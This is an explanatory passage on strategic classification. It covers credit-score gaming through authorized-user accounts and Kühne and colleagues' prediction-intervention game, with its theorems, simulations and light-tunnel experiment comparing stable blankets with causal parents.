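To estimate the possible gain, Avery and colleagues took 232,467 credit records from 2003 and added to each an account dating from 1987 with a $15,000 limit and no late payments. They then recalculated a credit score that Federal Reserve staff had built to resemble commercial scores. The extra account moved 28% of subprime borrowers (the riskiest band) and 35% of near-prime borrowers (the next band) into a higher band. It moved 50% of subprime borrowers who already had at most two accounts. These figures are rough upper bounds, because the accounts on sale may have been worse, and Avery and colleagues did not measure how many people bought one.

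Dropping these accounts makes the model less accurate, because accounts shared within a family help predict credit risk. Avery and colleagues suggest that the two people may support each other financially, or that the authorized user may manage the household's money. They measured accuracy by the largest gap, in percentage points, between the shares of bad and good borrowers who score below any given level. Refitting the model without the accounts lowered this gap from 57.1 to 57.0 overall, but from 42.7 to 40.2 for people with at most two accounts of their own. According to Kühne and colleagues, the score developer FICO announced in 2007 that its next model would exclude the accounts, but gave them less weight instead after warnings that excluding them might break the rule on spouses. Even genuine family accounts can make scores too high. Money magazine reports a newer study in which young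 people's scores rose by 22 to 42 points after relatives added them to a card, overstating their credit quality.

Web search had a similar problem. The owner of a web page can list terms in its keywords tag, which visitors do not see. Google (2009) reports that its search engine had ignored the tag for years because people stuffed it with irrelevant terms. Google later added a note to the post confirming that it still does not support the tag.

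The keywords tag is arguably an effect of the outcome, since an honest owner lists what the page is about. A shared credit card is not an effect of future repayment. The two go together because family finances influence both:

- page's subject → keywords ← owner's choice
- repayment ← family finances → shared account ← applicant's choice

The same reasoning applies to both cases because the variable people manipulate is a collider in each graph. Conditioning on it opens a path between their choices and the outcome.

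### The game

Kühne and colleagues model such situations as a *prediction-intervention game*, a kind of Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move before the other responds.

1. The *leader*, such as a lender, uses training data to choose a prediction function f and deploys it.
2. The *follower*, a person or group subject to the predictions, observes f and intervenes on any of the variables that have an arrow from E. This amounts to choosing an environment e, and the follower chooses one with the highest utility Vₑ(f).
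3. The leader incurs the risk Rₑ(f) in that environment.

The leader therefore wants the f that minimises

sup Rₑ(f) over all e in E\*(f),

where E\*(f) is the set of environments that the follower likes best, given f. If several are equally good for the follower, the leader assumes the worst of them. The follower can't act on the outcome directly, but may change it by changing its causes.

A single follower can represent a whole population. Each person's best action depends on their circumstances, so the population behaves as if one follower had chosen a rule for how to act in each set of circumstances. Kühne and colleagues also simulated separate individuals, and the results were almost identical to those with one follower.

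A borrower wants a high score and may not care whether it is accurate, so the follower's interests need not be opposed to the leader's. Even if the leader does not know what the follower wants, the leader's risk is at most the worst-case risk over all the environments the follower could choose. The theorem that the stable blanket has the lowest worst-case risk then applies under the same assumptions as before.

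A leader who knows the follower's motive can sometimes do better than the stable blanket. In the hospital example, the patient reading M and the control reading Q of a blood-sugar meter share the same drift. Suppose the drift is −1, and the follower wants a low average prediction and can either leave M alone or replace it with noise. If the leader uses (M − Q)/3, replacing M with noise would raise the average prediction from 0 to 1/3, so the follower leaves M alone. The risk is then 2/3, compared with 1 for the stable blanket, which always predicts 0. But the worst-case risk of (M − Q)/3 is 4/3, so a leader who doesn't know the motive has reason to avoid it.

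### Changing the score by changing a cause

If a model uses only the direct causes of the outcome, people can change their predictions only by changing a cause, and this changes the outcome too. Kühne and colleagues give the example of an insurer who predicts claims from a car's colour and its number of safety features. If the model uses both, customers can lower their premiums by choosing a different colour. If it uses only the safety features, they have to add more of them, which also makes a claim less likely.

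A model like this can even become more accurate when people respond to it. Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026) prove this in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* for a yes-or-no outcome that depends on recorded causes and a hidden factor. For example, suppose that people repay a loan if x + u is at least 0, where x measures income and the hidden factor u lies between −1 and 1. Repayment is then uncertain only for incomes between −1 and 1. A lender who approves only people with x of at least 1 at first rejects many who would repay. But if applicants are willing to raise x by up to 2 to get a loan, everyone with an uncertain income will raise it to 1 and repay. Anyone still below 1 started below −1 and would default, so the lender makes no errors. The same holds if applicants are willing to raise x by more than 2.

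If applicants are willing to raise x by at most 1, those who start between −1 and 0 stay where they are, and the lender wrongly rejects some of them. If the lender also rewards a feature that is correlated with repayment but doesn't cause it, applicants may work on improving that feature and still default. In Góis and colleagues' example, this feature is education, which they assume is linked to repayment only through social background.

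The argument depends on knowing which variables are causes. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) tries to do without a causal graph, arguing that the required domain knowledge is often unavailable in practice. Kühne and colleagues also cite a proof by Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020) that designing a classifier that encourages real improvement is at least as hard as finding the directions of the arrows in the causal graph.

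People can also change a cause only while somebody is measuring it. Kühne and colleagues cite research by Lee, Li and Liu on car insurers who monitor customers' driving for a limited time to set premiums. The drivers behaved differently while monitored, which made the predictions worse. Careful driving does prevent accidents, but the insurer needs to know how people will drive after the monitoring ends.

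### Stable effects and the follower's motive

Effects that the follower cannot manipulate are also hard to game. If a model predicts from an invariant set S, its average prediction in each environment equals the average outcome there:

𝔼ₑ[f_S(X)] = 𝔼ₑ[Y].

A group of borrowers therefore can't raise its average score without also raising its average rate of repayment. This holds whether the score is based on the stable blanket or only on the parents.

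Theorem 3 of Kühne and colleagues compares these two sets for two kinds of follower:

- an adversary, who wants the leader's risk to be as high as possible, so that Vₑ(f) = Rₑ(f);
- a follower who wants a high or low prediction but has to pay for changes, so that Vₑ(f) = 𝔼ₑ[α + βf(X) − cₑ(X)], where α and β are constants and the cost cₑ does not depend on f.

In both cases, the leader's risk after the follower has responded is no higher with the stable blanket than with the parents.

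The proof uses the earlier result that the stable blanket's risk is no higher than the parents' in any environment. Its highest risk, the one an adversary would cause, is therefore no higher either. For the second kind of follower, both models give the same average prediction in every environment, so they give the follower the same utility. The follower therefore chooses the same environment against either model, and the stable blanket does at least as well as the parents there.

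This result covers people whose reward is proportional to the prediction, such as customers whose premium rises steadily with their predicted risk. For other motives, the order can reverse, as Example 9 of Kühne and colleagues shows with a small model. We can describe it as a town deciding whether to join a health programme. Half of the residents get a disease without the programme, and a third get it with the programme. The programme also includes a test that is always right. Without the programme, the test result is always recorded as negative, so it carries no information.

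The programme is the outcome's only direct cause, and the test is a stable effect of the outcome. The town's dislike of a predicted risk grows with the square of the prediction, so the town chooses the option with the lower average squared prediction.

| Model uses | Average squared prediction, no programme | Average squared prediction, programme | Leader's risk, no programme | Leader's risk, programme |
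|---|---|---|---|---|
| programme only (parents) | 1/4 | 1/9 | 1/4 | 2/9 |
| programme and test (stable blanket) | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 0 |

If the model uses only the parents, the town joins and the leader's risk is 2/9. If the model uses the stable blanket, a third of the residents would get a predicted risk of 100% by joining, so the town stays out and the leader's risk is 1/4. The stable blanket would have made perfect predictions in the programme, but those predictions keep the town from joining, and more people get the disease.

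A cut-off can have the same effect. Suppose the residents do not mind high predictions as such, but an insurer refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 90%. If the model uses only the parents, the insurer refuses nobody, so the town joins for even a small benefit. If the model also uses the test, the insurer refuses a third of the residents, and the town joins only if the benefit outweighs the refusals. Lenders often use cut-offs, so Theorem 3 doesn't settle which set of predictors they should prefer.

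### Simulated followers

Kühne and colleagues simulated the game using their running example, which has five predictors. X1 and X2 are the parents of Y, X3 is a stable effect, X4 is a shifting effect, and X5 is downstream of X4. The follower can shift X1 and X4 by up to a bound b, and the shift in X4 may depend on Y. A neural network plays the follower, trained in one version to maximise the leader's squared error and in another to minimise the average prediction.

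The linear version gave the pattern described earlier, with flat errors for the parents and the stable blanket and a sharply rising error for the model with all five variables. We can calculate the sizes from the equations:

- Y = X1 + 0.8X2 + noise with variance 0.16
- X3 = 1.2Y + noise with variance 0.25
- X4 = 1.4Y + 0.55X2 + noise with variance 0.04

X5 adds nothing once X4 is known. The table gives the errors if the follower simply adds the same amount to everybody's X4.

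| Shift in X4 | Parents | Stable blanket | All variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.160 | 0.083 | 0.016 |
| 0.25 | 0.160 | 0.083 | 0.037 |
| 0.5 | 0.160 | 0.083 | 0.099 |
| 1 | 0.160 | 0.083 | 0.345 |

Before anyone responds, the full model is five times as accurate as the stable blanket because X4 measures Y very precisely. That precision also makes the full model rely heavily on X4, so it loses its advantage when X4 shifts by about 0.45, which is only about 14% of X4's standard deviation. A follower who tailors the shift to each person can increase the error more than the table shows.

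The nonlinear version used models fitted to 50,000 observations. About 80% of the slight rise in the stable blanket's error, mentioned earlier, came from a change in its true risk. The follower lowered X1 for most people, which moved Y to values where X3 is less informative about it. In the equation for X3, X3 hardly changes with Y near Y = −0.7. The rest came from errors in the fitted function, which the follower can exploit by moving people to where the function is wrong. When Kühne and colleagues increased the training sample from 1,000 to 50,000, the curves for the parents and the stable blanket became flatter, but the full model remained unstable.

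### The light tunnel

Kühne and colleagues also played the game on a real device, the tunnel with a light source and sensors described earlier. The outcome is whether the first infrared sensor reads above 12,500. The seven predictors are the lamp's three colour settings and the infrared and visible-light readings at two positions further along. After the outcome is known, the follower can change the readings at the last position with a small infrared lamp and a rotating polariser that dims the light.

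The leader had 10,000 observations from each of three training environments. In one, the lamp and the polariser were off. In the other two, they operated only when the outcome was positive, with different strengths. This made the last infrared sensor a very good predictor in training. To lower the average prediction, the follower could choose from 49 candidate environments. In some of these, the devices operated only when the outcome was negative. A bound limited the choice to the environments most similar to a reference setting.

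The follower could lower the average prediction substantially only if the model used all seven predictors. Stabilized classification, which looks for sets that are both invariant and predictive, tested all 128 sets of predictors and kept only the one made up of the colour settings and the two middle sensors. Once the follower had at least five environments to choose from, stabilized classification tied for the lowest error with a model given this set directly.

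The graph described earlier, with a hidden influence on all the sensors, implies the same set. Kühne and colleagues added that influence after testing the original graph on the same training data, which makes this agreement weaker evidence. The method could detect the problem with the last two sensors only because the lamp and polariser varied in training.

The test was also milder than a reader might expect from the number 49. Even at the loosest bound Kühne and colleagues report, the follower could choose from only 24 environments, and these included only the weakest reversals.

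### Responses that the theory does not cover

A computer program played the follower in all these experiments, so they provide no evidence about how real people respond. Real cases are also hard to study. Avery and colleagues note that it is difficult, if not impossible, to identify bought accounts in credit records.

The leader's best strategy is also unknown in general. Theorem 3 compares two sets of predictors, and the worst-case theorem assumes that strong interventions are possible. Kühne and colleagues leave open what a leader should do when followers can make only limited changes, as is true of most people. They also assume that the leader chooses a model once, but lenders can retrain their models on data from people who have already responded. Kühne and colleagues cite Perdomo and colleagues (2020), who show that repeated retraining can settle on a stable model, but that model may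 not have the lowest risk.

As the statin example showed, the old stable blanket can fail if people start to base their actions on the outcome. Kühne and colleagues consider it realistic to assume this won't happen when people act before they can see the consequences, for example when they prepare an application. The assumption is less realistic when people act after seeing the outcome, or when they change one feature, see how the score changes and then change another.

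Borrowers may also know more than the lender about whether they will repay. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 applicants will repay, and that 40% of those who will repay and 20% of those who will default are authorized users on a relative's card. Then 89% of the authorized users repay, compared with 75% of the other applicants. Now suppose that 100 more of the people who will default pay to be added to a stranger's card. Then only 70% of the authorized users repay, compared with 89% of the other applicants. A model that gives these accounts a smaller weight, as FICO chose to do, would still raise the scores of authorized users, even though they are now more likely to default.
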